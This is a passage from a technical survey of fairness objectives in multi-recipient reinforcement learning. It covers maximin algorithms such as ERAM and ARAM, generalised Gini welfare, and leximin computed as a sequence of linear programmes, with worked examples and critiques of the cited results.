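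Such a method has average-iterate convergence, meaning that the average over all rounds approaches the solution even if no single round does. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the current policy and weights approach it. Average-iterate convergence is harder to use in practice because averaging the parameters of many neural networks doesn't generally average their occupancy measures. Engineers could store all the policies and pick one at random at the start of each run, but in the one-state problem this is the single coin flip again, which leaves one recipient with nothing.

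Byeon and colleagues call their algorithm ERAM, for "entropy-regularized adversary for max-min". When the learner can store a probability for every action in every state (the tabular case), each iteration makes these two updates:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1−ε) · exp(ε Q(s,a)/κ),

w_new,i ∝ w_i^β · exp(−(1−β) J_i/τ).

The symbol ∝ means that the algorithm rescales the results to add up to 1. Each update is a compromise between a player's old choice and its best reply to the other player's current choice. The step size ε and the memory β, both between 0 and 1, determine how far each player moves. For example, suppose the weights are equal, the returns are 18 and 12, τ is 5 and β is 0.67. One update changes the weights to about 0.40 and 0.60. If the returns stayed the same, further updates would take them to 0.23 and 0.77.

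When the number of groups is not very large, the weight update takes little compute because it needs only n returns and a few exponentials. For larger problems, Byeon and colleagues replace the policy update with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update.

### The adversary's bonus turns the minimum into a soft minimum

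The entropy bonus on the weights means that ERAM doesn't quite keep the exact minimum. To see what it optimises instead, let w* be the soft-minimum weights for a given policy:

w*_i = exp(−J_i/τ)/Z, where Z = Σ_j exp(−J_j/τ).

Taking logarithms gives J_i = −τ ln w*_i − τ ln Z. Substituting this into the part of the objective that depends on the weights gives

Σ_i w_i J_i − τH(w) = τ Σ_i w_i ln(w_i/w*_i) − τ ln Z.

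The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between w and w*, a standard measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. It is never negative and is zero only when w equals w*. The adversary's best choice is therefore w*, which gives the value −τ ln Z, the soft minimum of the returns.

At its solution, ERAM's policy therefore maximises softmin(J) + κH(π). Apart from the policy bonus κH(π), this is the same objective as in gradient ascent on the soft minimum. However, ERAM's weights move only part of the way at each update, so one bad batch of estimates shifts them less than it would shift weights that a learner recomputes from scratch.

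The error bound from the soft minimum carries over with one more term for the policy bonus. The worst-off recipient loses at most

τ ln n + κ ln|A|/(1−γ)

compared with the true maximin policy, where |A| is the number of actions. Both coefficients therefore have to be small if the solution is to be close to maximin.

The soft minimum also removes much of the indeterminacy by itself. If two policies with different returns both maximised it, a mixture of the two would score higher, so only one list of returns can be optimal. Gradient ascent on the soft minimum therefore moved towards the half-and-half mixture without a policy bonus. This may be why Byeon and colleagues could set the policy's entropy coefficient to just 0.000001 in their neural-network experiments.

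Their second algorithm, ARAM (for "adaptively regularized adversary"), changes what the adversary's bonus favours. Maximising the entropy of the weights is the same as keeping them close to equal. ARAM keeps them close to a reference list c instead, where

c_i ∝ exp(E[r_i r_i′])

and i′ is the recipient with the lowest return in the last batch. The same algebra as before shows that the adversary now reaches −τ ln Σ_i c_i exp(−J_i/τ), a soft minimum in which some recipients count for more than others. Because c changes with the policy, ARAM has no fixed objective, and Byeon and colleagues leave its theory to future work.

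Byeon and colleagues motivate ARAM by noting that recipients' rewards are probably correlated in real problems, so it makes sense to give extra weight to recipients whose rewards move with those of the worst off. But E[r_i r_i′] is the average product of the rewards, not their correlation. If two recipients get constant rewards of 1 and 3, multiplying each by the worse-off recipient's reward gives 1 and 3, and c puts 88% of the weight on the better-off recipient. If the rewards are −3 and −1, as with waiting times, the products are 9 and 3, and nearly all the weight goes to the worse-off recipient. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore reverse which recipient gets more weight, even though it doesn't change who is worst off.

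### What the convergence theorem covers

Byeon and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for ERAM in the tabular case. If the learner evaluates each policy exactly, upper bounds on the errors in the policy, the weights and the action values are multiplied by at most 1 − ε²/2 in each iteration. Reaching a tolerance x therefore takes on the order of (1/ε²) ln(1/x) iterations. The proof requires the weights to move more slowly than the policy, with 1 − β equal to ε², and limits the step size ε to about 0.04 when γ is 0.9. At that step size, the error bounds take about 2,900 iterations to shrink tenfold.

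If the learner has to estimate returns from samples, the bound on the number of samples for each pair of state and action is on the order of

n / ((1−γ)³ ε⁶ x²),

leaving out logarithmic factors. With four recipients, γ at 0.9, ε at 0.04 and a tolerance of 0.1, this expression is about 10^14. It is an upper bound, and actual learning may need far fewer samples, but it gives no practical guide to how many.

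A bigger problem is the condition that the theorem places on the adversary's bonus. If r_max is the largest absolute reward, the theorem requires

τ ≥ 12 n (r_max + κ ln|A|)² / (κ (1−γ)⁴).

With four recipients, four actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the bound is about 6.2 million, while no return can exceed 10. The optimal weights therefore differ by less than two parts in a million, so the learner is in effect maximising the average return. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, a τ of only 5 is enough for the soft minimum to select policy A, which leaves Chloe with 1.

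Other values of κ don't help. For any κ, (r_max + κ ln|A|)² is at least 4κ r_max ln|A|, so τ must be at least

48 n r_max ln|A| / (1−γ)⁴.

Two recipients' returns can differ by at most 2r_max/(1−γ). Dividing this by the smallest permitted τ gives (1−γ)³/(24 n ln|A|), which is largest, at about 0.03, with two recipients, two actions and γ = 0. The largest optimal weight is therefore at most about 3% above the smallest, so the theorem guarantees convergence only when the objective is close to the average return. Byeon and colleagues correctly remark that small coefficients bring the solution close to true maximin, but the theorem doesn't apply to coefficients that small.

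The proof in the appendix leads to the same condition, so the fourth power of 1−γ is not a misprint. The proof tracks how errors carry over between iterations. An error in the weights can shift the action values by an amount proportional to 1/(τ(1−γ)), and an error in the policy can shift the returns by an amount proportional to 1/(κ(1−γ)²). Each error contributes to the other. To show that both shrink to zero, the proof needs the product of these effects to stay below a fraction of 1−γ, which supplies the fourth factor. The proof also rounds some quantities up, but even without the rounding, the argument in the example above fails once τ falls below about 1.8 million.

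This condition is sufficient for convergence but may not be necessary, and the tabular experiments suggest that ERAM converges at much smaller values of τ. Byeon and colleagues generated random problems with two to four states, two to six recipients, rewards from 1 to 20 and γ at 0.95. For these problems, the theorem would require τ to be between 31 and 93 billion. They set τ to 0.05, which lowers the worst-off recipient's return by at most 0.09 when every return is at least 20.

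They measured progress by the Nash gap. This is the amount the learner could gain by switching to the best policy for the current weights, plus the amount the adversary could gain by putting all the weight on the lowest return, excluding both entropy bonuses. The policy's lowest return is always within this gap of the best achievable minimum. The gap, averaged over 50 random problems of each size, fell quickly within 5,000 steps. On three problems with two states each, ERAM approached the best value and stayed near it, while Park and colleagues' method kept oscillating.

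A different algorithm may offer a useful guarantee. Cen and colleagues proved that it converges in a wider class of two-player games, and Byeon and colleagues report that the proof carries over to maximin learning if both players use matching step sizes and entropy coefficients. Matching the coefficients would mean setting τ to κ/(1−γ), which is 1 in the example with four recipients. The smoothing would then lower the worst-off recipient's return by at most 1.4. The proof doesn't cover ERAM, which uses different step sizes for its two players.

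### Results on traffic signals

The main test of the neural-network versions was again a simulated junction. In Base-4, each of the four roads was a recipient. Traffic was more uneven in Asym-4, where two roads each supplied 40% of the cars and the other two supplied 10% each. Asym-16 had the same flow but treated each of the 16 lanes as a recipient. For each policy, Byeon and colleagues averaged each recipient's returns over 32 episodes, took the lowest average, and then averaged that figure over five training runs.

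They compared ERAM and ARAM with the 2024 algorithm and three other baselines. GGF-PPO uses PPO too, but puts all the weight on whichever recipient currently has the lowest return. GGF-DQN is a deep Q-learner that aims to maximise the expected minimum of each run. Avg-DQN maximises the average reward.

| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
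| Park and colleagues | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| GGF-PPO | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| GGF-DQN | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| Avg-DQN | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

The most informative comparison is between ERAM and GGF-PPO, because both train the policy with PPO and differ mainly in how they set the weights. ERAM's lowest return was about 20% better in all three scenarios, which supports spreading out the weights and changing them gradually. The settings Byeon and colleagues selected imply a τ of about 2.5, 16 and 5 in the three scenarios. Smoothing could therefore lower the return of the worst-off road or lane by at most 23, and returns were in the thousands, so the objective was very close to the exact minimum.

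The new algorithms also needed much less computation than Park and colleagues' 2024 algorithm. In Base-4, ERAM trained in 111 minutes and ARAM in 120, compared with 346 for the 2024 algorithm and 122 for GGF-PPO. In Asym-16, ERAM took about 6 hours and the 2024 algorithm nearly 19. In the four-road scenarios, each weight update involved 13,704 network parameters, down from 274,084, mostly because the new algorithms didn't use 20 copies of the network.

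Some of the differences in performance are less certain. Byeon and colleagues report no measure of spread for these returns and used only five training runs. ERAM's lead over GGF-DQN in Asym-16 is under 3%. In Asym-4, the order of ARAM and ERAM depends on how the score is computed. Park and colleagues averaged each road's return over the training runs, then took the lowest average. By that measure ERAM beats ARAM, at −2,568 against −2,589. The older measure can also hide unfairness, because if each training run produces a policy that neglects a different road, the averages look balanced. It gives the 2024 algorithm a score of −1,455 in Base-4, compared with −1,681 when each policy is scored separately.

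ERAM also needs careful tuning. Byeon and colleagues tried 63 combinations of β and the adversary's step size in each scenario. With the worst combination in Base-4, ERAM's lowest return was around −6,000, far below that of the learner that maximised the average. ERAM did badly when β was close to 0, because the weights then depended little on their previous values and could jump from one recipient to another. ARAM was less sensitive in that scenario, with a worst result of around −1,700.

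In three smaller environments, ARAM again had the highest minimum. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, where the two populations are the recipients, it scored 31, compared with 27 for ERAM, GGF-PPO and the 2024 algorithm. The rewards there are positive, so the reference list c can favour the larger population, and the argument about correlated rewards does not clearly explain ARAM's good result.

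## Weighting people by rank with generalised Gini welfare

The soft minimum and ERAM's adversary give recipients more weight the further behind they are. Generalised Gini welfare, which J. A. Weymark introduced in 1981 for measuring income inequality, weights them only by their rank. An engineer fixes a list of weights in advance, and the largest goes to whoever is currently worst off, the next largest to the second worst off, and so on.

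Write J_(1) ≤ J_(2) ≤ … ≤ J_(n) for the returns sorted from lowest to highest. The welfare function is

G(J) = Σ_k w_k J_(k), with w_1 > w_2 > … > w_n > 0,

and the weights add up to 1. A common choice is to halve the weight at each rank, which gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for three recipients. Returns of (3, 3, 7) then score (12 + 6 + 7)/7 = 3.57, and returns of (2, 3, 10) score (8 + 6 + 10)/7 = 3.43. The first outcome wins although its total is 13 and the other's is 15. The best-off recipient's weight is a quarter of the worst-off recipient's, so a gain of 3 at the top doesn't make up for a loss of 1 at the bottom.

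### Efficiency, impartiality and equity

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair solution to have three properties. Efficiency means the solution is Pareto-optimal. Impartiality means it treats identical recipients alike, so swapping two recipients' returns leaves the score unchanged. Equity means it satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving some return from a better-off recipient to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

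Positive weights ensure efficiency, because raising anybody's return raises the score. Sorting the returns ensures impartiality. Equity follows from the decreasing weights, which is easiest to see after rewriting the function. Let L_k be the sum of the k lowest returns. Then

G(J) = Σ_k (w_k − w_(k+1)) L_k, where w_(n+1) = 0.

For (3, 3, 7), the sums L_k are 3, 6 and 13 and their coefficients are 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7, so the score is again 3.57. A transfer to a worse-off recipient keeps the overall total the same, lowers none of the other sums and raises at least one. Since all the coefficients are positive, the transfer raises the score.

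The average and the minimum each lack one of these properties. The average uses equal weights, so a transfer doesn't change the score. The minimum uses weights of (1, 0, 0), so a Pareto-inferior policy can tie for first place, as policy D did under maximin. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows neighbouring weights to be equal and the lowest weights to be zero, so its version of the family includes both the average and maximin.

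Generalised Gini welfare can handle negative returns more easily than alpha-fairness because adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to every score. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which studies many loosely linked processes, lists generalised Gini among the functions that meet its conditions without modification, whereas Nash welfare must first be converted to a geometric mean.

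### From the average to leximin

Suppose each weight is r times the next. At r = 1 the function is the average, and as r grows it approaches the minimum. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, policy A, which leaves Chloe with 1, still scores highest under the halving weights (r = 2), with 4.14 against 3.86 for both B and C. Policy C, the leximin choice, scores highest only when r is above about 2.35.

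The ranking of outcomes approaches leximin as r tends to infinity, as *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) explains. Suppose that all returns lie within a range of width R, and that any two different returns differ by at least δ. Then r ≥ 1 + R/δ is enough to match the leximin ranking, because an advantage of δ at the lowest rank where two outcomes differ outweighs any disadvantages at higher ranks. With returns between 0 and 10 and a δ of 1, r = 11 is enough, which makes each weight 11 times the next. With eight recipients, the largest weight is then about 19 million times the smallest. That ratio is roughly at the precision limit of the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, so the best-off recipient's contribution starts to be lost in rounding.

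If returns can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no fixed list of weights is steep enough to reproduce leximin. Even at r = 11, a gain of more than 1.1 for the second-worst-off recipient outweighs a loss of 0.1 for the worst off. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* cites Moulin's stronger result that no function turning a list of returns into a single number can represent leximin. The sequential method avoids this limit by solving a series of problems instead of maximising one number.

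### Adding rank weights to standard algorithms

Generalised Gini welfare is also the lowest weighted sum that anyone can get by reassigning the weights among the recipients:

G(J) = min over σ of Σ_i w_σ(i) J_i,

where σ runs over all the ways to order the recipients. Pairing the largest weight with the smallest return, and so on up the list, makes the sum as low as possible. Maximising G is therefore a game like the one in ERAM, except that the adversary can only reshuffle a fixed list of weights. As a minimum of linear functions, G is concave in the returns, so the problem is again concave over occupancy measures. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng solved it by linear programming in 2013 for the case where the rewards and transition probabilities are known.

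In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three deep reinforcement learning algorithms for the case where they are unknown. In GGF-DQN, a deep Q-network predicts n values for each action, one per recipient. When the learner updates these predictions, it assumes that the next action a′ will be the one that maximises G(r + γQ(s′,a′)). This rule applies G to each possible next state separately and then averages the results, so, as Siddique and colleagues point out, GGF-DQN optimises only a lower bound on the welfare of the expected returns.

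GGF-PPO and GGF-A2C use policy gradients instead. (A2C, or advantage actor–critic, is an older relative of PPO.) They estimate each recipient's return from the starting states, sort the estimates, and combine the recipients' gradients, weighted by rank. This directly targets the welfare of the expected returns and allows the policy to be random. Byeon and colleagues' traffic experiments use GGF-PPO as a baseline, with all the weight on the lowest rank.

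Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms with halving weights in three simulations: the sea otter and abalone model, with two recipients; a road junction with four roads; and a data centre that divides bandwidth among 16 computers. They averaged results over 50 runs in the first two simulations and 20 in the data centre. Chadès and colleagues, who built the original sea otter and abalone model, had rewarded the lower of the two species' scores at each step, which is a different problem from raising the lower return.

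In all three, the new versions had higher welfare scores than the ordinary algorithms and spread returns more evenly, but this lowered the average return in the wildlife and traffic simulations. GGF-DQN did well with the two species, but GGF-PPO scored best at the junction, perhaps because fairness there requires a random policy. These comparisons show that training on welfare raises it, but they don't include a maximin learner. With 16 computers, halving weights come fairly close to maximin, because the four worst-off computers have 94% of the weight and the best-off one has 0.0015%.

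### Discounted and average rewards

Discounting makes early rewards count for more, which may be wrong for a system that runs indefinitely. The alternative is to maximise the welfare of each recipient's long-run average reward per step. Most deep learning algorithms need discounting, so Siddique and colleagues asked how much a policy loses on the average-reward objective if it is optimal for the discounted one. They bound the loss by

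R̄(1−γ)[ρ(σ_1) + ρ(σ_γ)], where ρ(σ) = σ / (γ − (1−γ)σ).

Here R̄ measures the size of the rewards, and σ_1 and σ_γ measure roughly how long the average-optimal and discounted-optimal policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour. Siddique and colleagues conclude that the loss vanishes as γ approaches 1.

That conclusion doesn't hold in general. Suppose a machine serves one recipient while it stays in state 1 and another while it stays in state 2. Each step of service gives a reward of 1, and switching states takes a step that rewards nobody. The machine starts in state 1, and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. For any γ above 1/2, the best discounted policy is to leave state 1 with probability 1−γ at each step and then stay in state 2 forever. At γ = 0.99, this gives each recipient a discounted return of about 49.7. But the machine leaves state 1 after about 100 steps on average, and the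 first recipient gets nothing from then on, so the long-run average rewards are 0 and 1 and the welfare is 1/3. A policy that switches with probability 0.01 in either state gives each recipient a long-run average of 0.495.

Moving γ closer to 1 only postpones the switch. The bound requires γ > σ_γ/(σ_γ + 1), which never holds in this example because the discounted-optimal policy takes longer to settle as γ rises, with σ_γ = 1/(1−γ). With a single recipient and finitely many states and actions, this can't happen, because some deterministic policy remains optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

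The problem may not be common in practice. At the simulated junction, GGF-PPO had similar welfare scores at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. However, a designer who cares about the long run should check the average rewards as well as the discounted returns.

### One network for many sets of weights

The 2020 algorithms need retraining for each new set of weights. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains one network that takes the weights as an input. The learner samples many sets of weights during training, and users choose theirs afterwards. The method builds on Envelope, which learns the best policy for every fixed weighted sum, but selects actions using G instead of the weighted sum.

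The basic version of the method, F-MDQ, uses only future rewards. FN-MDQ also tracks what each recipient has received so far, as Fan and colleagues' Nash learner does. FNS-MDQ tracks past rewards too, and can also choose actions at random.

The theory behind the method includes a claim that at least one welfare-maximising policy is also optimal for some fixed weighted sum. This is true if policies can be random, but it can fail if they must be deterministic. In the one-state problem with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the best deterministic policy under weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is to choose (1, 1), which no fixed weighted sum selects. It scores 1 per step, compared with 0.6 for either of the other actions and 1.5 for an even mixture of those two. The claim therefore doesn't cover F-MDQ and FN-MDQ, which choose actions deterministically.

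As with the minimum, memory cannot increase the generalised Gini welfare of expected discounted returns if the policy can be random, as Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020. Memory can still help a deterministic policy.

The experiments used three tasks: the otters and abalone; a grid where the agent gathers gold, gems and stones; and a web shop that advertises seven products. Over five training runs each, the new methods had higher welfare scores than Envelope and two other multi-objective algorithms. FNS-MDQ scored highest on the first two tasks.

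FNS-MDQ also had the largest hypervolume in all three settings. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies matches or beats, so it measures the range of available trade-offs, not their fairness. The lead was clear in the gathering task, at 24.4 compared with 17.5 for the best baseline (in units of 100,000), but it was less than 4% in the other two settings, which is within the reported spread.

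A further test with the otters and abalone used the weights (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), and the new methods gave more balanced populations than Envelope. But generalised Gini welfare requires the weights in descending order, so the first and last settings are identical, and the middle one is the average. A user can decide how much priority the worse-off species gets, but can't make otters count more than abalone.

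### Making a trained policy fairer without retraining it

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, start from a policy already trained to maximise total reward. They leave it unchanged and train a separate network, QFair, to estimate how much each action would add to welfare. They train QFair on runs of the original policy with some random actions mixed in. The method also needs separate observations of each recipient's reward while it runs.

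QFair receives the current state s and the list R of rewards collected so far. Its reward for a step is the change in welfare, G(R + r) − G(R). At each step, the combined policy then chooses actions with probabilities

π′(a|s,R) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(λ Q(s,R,a)),

where Q is QFair's estimate, rescaled so that its values across the actions have mean 0 and variance 1. A λ of zero gives the original policy, and a larger λ gives welfare more influence.

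The changes in welfare over a run add up to the welfare of the final totals, so QFair estimates the expected welfare of each run. Siddique and colleagues state that their goal is the welfare of expected returns and treat the two objectives as equivalent. As with the minimum, the two can favour different policies.

In the otter and abalone model, the adjusted policies had the most even populations and the highest minimum of all the methods, including those trained on welfare from the start. Two harder tests gave a different result. One was a maze of four rooms with three resources, and the other a field where four crops regrow at different speeds. These are the results for PPO, averaged over 10 training runs in the maze and 5 in the field:

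| Method | Maze: total | Maze: lowest return | Crops: total | Crops: lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 290 | 0.03 | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO adjusted by QFair | 296 | 0.22 | 804 | 0.03 |
| GGF-PPO | 280 | 57 | 483 | 52 |

QFair barely helped the worst-off resource. In the field, the original policy got nearly all its reward from one crop, and the adjusted policy still got about 90% from one. This is partly because π′ gives zero probability to any action that the original policy never takes. QFair also estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent follows the original policy afterwards. Walking to a neglected crop takes many steps, so the first step is probably estimated to be worthless if the agent is then expected to turn back.

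The rise in the total from 700 to 804 also shows that the original policy was far from optimal for its own objective, so it doesn't establish that a fair policy can match the highest achievable total.

Training on welfare from the start was unreliable too. GGF-A2C had a lowest return of 2.8 in the maze and 0.00 in the field, and GGF-DQN had 0.24 and 0.05. Only GGF-PPO greatly improved the return for the worst-off resource.

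The field results also show that a welfare score can rise considerably without helping the worst off. With halving weights, the welfare score of the average returns is about 47 under the original policy and between 59 and 64 under the adjusted policy. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the crops in the middle ranks, and the lowest return stays close to zero.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

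Every strictly decreasing list of positive weights satisfies efficiency, impartiality and equity, so these conditions don't determine which weights to use. The choice can change which outcome ranks higher. With weights that halve at each rank, (3, 3, 7) beats (2, 3, 10). With weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, the two tie. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, (2, 3, 10) wins by 4.35 to 4.00.

Halving weights also depend on the number of recipients in a way that is hard to justify. Suppose three more people join Ana, Ben and Chloe, and their returns match those of the original three under every policy. The trade-off is unchanged, but the halving weights now select policy C, which scores 3.48, instead of A, which scores 2.71. Each pair of identical people has four times the weight of the next pair, so doubling the population has the same effect as raising r from 2 to 4.

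One response is to look for further axioms that settle the matter. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (2026) describes a family of weightings that satisfy its basic axioms but rank outcomes differently. Adding an axiom it calls dual independence excludes them and leaves a constant weight along the Lorenz curve, which plots the cumulative share of the worst off. For a finite group, this means rank weights that fall in equal steps, such as 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. People can still disagree about whether to accept the extra axiom. Equal steps also give the worst-off person little priority in a large group, with only about 2% of the total weight among 100 people.

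Another response is that the choice is a value judgement, which mathematics shouldn't be expected to make. *LEMUR* (2026), on learning from the preferences of several teachers, reports welfare with halving weights but treats the choice of welfare function as a normative question. The soft minimum and alpha-fairness also need a parameter, but rank weights at least have a plain meaning. With r = 2, a gain of 1 for someone is worth a gain of 2 for the person one rank above. This rate is the same whether the two people are nearly equal or far apart, which makes it easy to explain but ignores how badly off the worst-off person is. A designer can also report how far the result depends on the weights. In the example with three people, A wins for every r below 2.35 and C for every r above it, so people only have to agree on whether r should be above or below 2.35.

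Another objection is that a recipient's weight jumps when two recipients swap ranks. If one return rises from 2.99 to 3.01 while the others stay at 3 and 7, that recipient's halving weight drops from 4/7 to 2/7. The welfare score hardly moves, from 3.566 to 3.574, because the two recipients have equal returns when they swap. The jump therefore doesn't make the ranking of policies erratic, but the gradient changes abruptly at a tie, and a learner with a fixed step size can keep overshooting, as it does with the exact minimum. The change is smaller than for the minimum, where the whole weight moves from one recipient to the other, but it grows as the weights get steeper and the objective approaches leximin.

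## Computing leximin as a sequence of problems

Steep rank weights only approximate the leximin ranking, but an algorithm can also follow the definition of leximin directly, one rank at a time.

Suppose policy X gives three recipients returns of (2, 3, 9) and policy Y gives them (2, 6, 5). Maximin ranks the policies equally because the lowest return is 2 under both. Leximin prefers Y because its second-lowest return is 5 instead of 3. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which is about fair prediction, defends leximin on the grounds that the worst-off recipient loses nothing when priority passes to the next worst off. It adds that, under some conditions, leximin's solution is Pareto-optimal, which maximin doesn't guarantee. However, choosing Y over X reduces the third recipient's return by 4 and the total from 14 to 13.

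A random policy does better than Y. If the designer uses X with probability p and Y otherwise, the expected returns are (2, 6 − 3p, 5 + 4p).

- **Stage 1** maximises the lowest return. It is 2 whatever p is, so this stage guarantees the first recipient 2 and leaves p open.
- **Stage 2** holds the first recipient at 2 and maximises the lower of the other two returns. As p rises, 6 − 3p falls and 5 + 4p grows, so the best point is where they meet, at p = 1/7. Both returns are then 39/7, or about 5.57.

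Neither of these returns can rise unless the other falls, so the procedure stops at (2, 5.57, 5.57).

### Deciding whose return to fix

The same procedure works on occupancy measures. Let F be the set of recipients whose returns the algorithm has already fixed, and c_i the level at which it fixed recipient i. F starts empty. Each stage solves a linear programme, which is to maximise c subject to

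Σ_(s,a) d(s,a) r_i(s,a) ≥ c for every recipient i outside F,

Σ_(s,a) d(s,a) r_i(s,a) ≥ c_i for every recipient i in F,

along with the balance conditions and d(s,a) ≥ 0. The algorithm then finds recipients who get exactly c in every solution of this programme, adds them to F at that level and moves on to the next stage. When F contains everyone, dividing d as before gives the policy.

The final list of returns is unique, even if several policies achieve it. If two different lists were both optimal, their average would be better than either, as (2, 4, 4) is better than (2, 3, 5) and (2, 5, 3). Gangam, Garg and colleagues (2024), who study how to divide a joint profit fairly, use this argument to prove uniqueness for linear programmes in *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games*.

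The difficult step is deciding whom to add to F. *Lexicographic Minimax Load Balancing for T-Adaptive Segment Routing* (2026), which applies the same kind of rule to network traffic, notes that who occupies each rank is part of the decision. Suppose a policy Z with returns of (2, 2, 4) is also available, and the solver happens to return it at stage 1. If the algorithm then adds both recipients with a return of 2 to F, stage 2 maximises the third recipient's return alone and selects X. The second recipient ends up with 3 instead of 5.57, and later stages can't correct this because they guarantee that recipient a return of only 2.

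One test maximises the return of each recipient at the bottom in turn, while everyone else keeps at least their guaranteed level. If the result is still c, the recipient is "saturated" and the algorithm can safely fix their return at c. Here the second recipient could get 6, so only the first is saturated. But each test is another linear programme, so with n recipients the procedure may need up to n(n+3)/2 programmes, which is 5,150 for 100 recipients.

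Gangam and colleagues describe a test that needs less computation and generalises earlier work by Nace and Orlin. It uses the dual variables, which are the adversary's weights on the recipients outside F. Any recipient with a positive weight gets exactly c in every solution. Since the weights add up to 1, at least one is positive, so each stage fixes at least one recipient and n programmes are enough. In the example, the stage 1 weights are (1, 0, 0) even if the solver returns Z. At stage 2 the other two recipients have weights of 4/7 and 3/7, so the algorithm fixes both and finishes after two programmes. The test can miss a saturated recipient whose weight is zero, but then the next stage produces the same c and the algorithm repeats the test.

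This test can't be applied directly to ERAM, because ERAM's entropy bonus keeps every weight above zero. At returns of (2, 5.57, 5.57) and τ = 1, the weights are about 0.95, 0.03 and 0.03. An algorithm that fixed every agent with a positive weight would stop after the first stage, so an engineer would have to choose a cutoff for the weights.

### Constraining sums instead of naming recipients

Testing for saturation can also fail when the solver is slightly inaccurate. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two recipients who share a total of 1. The leximin solution gives each 0.5, but suppose the solver returns 0.49. Either recipient could then get 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so neither counts as saturated and the algorithm may never finish. Treating nearly saturated recipients as saturated would let it finish but wouldn't guarantee a good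 result.

They use a different algorithm, which Ogryczak and Śliwiński published in 2006 and which never has to decide who is saturated. As in the Gini formula, let L_k be the sum of the k lowest returns. At stage t, the algorithm maximises z_t subject to

L_k ≥ z_1 + … + z_k for every k from 1 to t,

where z_1 to z_(t−1) are the values from earlier stages. This is called the ordered-outcomes form. In the example, stage 1 gives z_1 = 2. The two lowest returns add up to at most 7.57, so z_2 = 5.57. Stage 3 maximises the total while keeping both of these guarantees, which gives z_3 = 5.57. If the solver returns Z at stage 1, it does no harm, because the only thing that passes to the next stage is the number 2.

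The algorithm constrains sums because the k-th lowest return is not concave. Returns of (0, 10) and (10, 0) both have a second-lowest return of 10, but their average, (5, 5), has only 5. L_k is concave, as it is the lowest total for any group of k recipients. Writing one constraint for each group would require 2^n − 1 constraints. (*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a linear programme for generalised Gini welfare that also has exponentially many constraints, and solves it with the ellipsoid method, which doesn't need to list them all.) Ogryczak and Śliwiński avoid the long list with the identity

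L_k = max over y of [ k·y − Σ_i max(0, y − J_i) ].

For returns of (2, 3, 9) and k = 2, setting y to 3 gives 6 − 1 = 5, the sum of the two smallest returns. The linear programme needs one extra variable y_k for each k, and one variable m_(k,i) for the amount by which recipient i's return falls short of y_k.

The ordered-outcomes form requires n programmes, and the one at stage t has t(n+1) of these auxiliary variables. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 recipients, the last programme has 10,000 variables for the occupancy measure and 10,100 auxiliary ones. It also has 1,000 balance conditions and 10,100 constraints on returns, not counting those that keep variables non-negative. The method based on dual weights also needs up to n programmes, but each has n constraints on returns and only one variable besides those for the occupancy measure. The ordered-outcomes form is therefore larger,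 but it tolerates an inexact solver.

### What counts as approximately leximin

"Approximately leximin" is hard to define because a small concession by the worst-off recipient can allow large gains for others. Suppose the leximin solution is (1, 2, 3), but (0.9, 1000, 1000) is also possible. If every sorted return only had to reach 90% of its leximin value, (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) would qualify, even though the others gain nothing from the worst-off recipient's concession. A stricter rule might require each return to reach 90% of the highest value possible after the concessions allowed at lower ranks. The second-lowest return would then have to be at least 900, so the leximin solution itself would fail.

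Hartman and colleagues define approximation through a comparison between outcomes, for returns that are never negative. Let α be a factor of at most 1 and ε an error of at least 0. An outcome v is substantially better than u if, at some rank k,

v_(k) > (u_(k) + ε)/α, and v_(j) ≥ u_(j) for every j < k.

An outcome is approximately leximin-optimal if no possible outcome is substantially better. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0, (1, 2, 3) and (0.9, 1000, 1000) qualify, but (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) does not. In the three-recipient example, policy Y does not qualify because 5.57 is just above 5/0.9 ≈ 5.56.

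If the solver at every stage finds at least α times the best value minus ε, the ordered-outcomes algorithm returns an approximate leximin solution with factors

α²/(1 − α + α²) and ε/(1 − α + α²).

A solver with α = 0.9 therefore guarantees 0.89, and one with α = 0.5 guarantees 1/3. A purely additive error doesn't grow. These factors don't depend on the number of recipients, but that number does matter if the solver sometimes fails. A solver that succeeds 99% of the time completes 100 stages without a failure only about 37% of the time, unless the algorithm repeats each stage and keeps the best result.

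The guarantee also assumes that every solution exactly satisfies the constraints from earlier stages. A learner that estimates returns from samples can't verify this with certainty, and noise in the estimates can also cause it to misidentify which agents are worst off.

### Leximin from a solver for weighted sums

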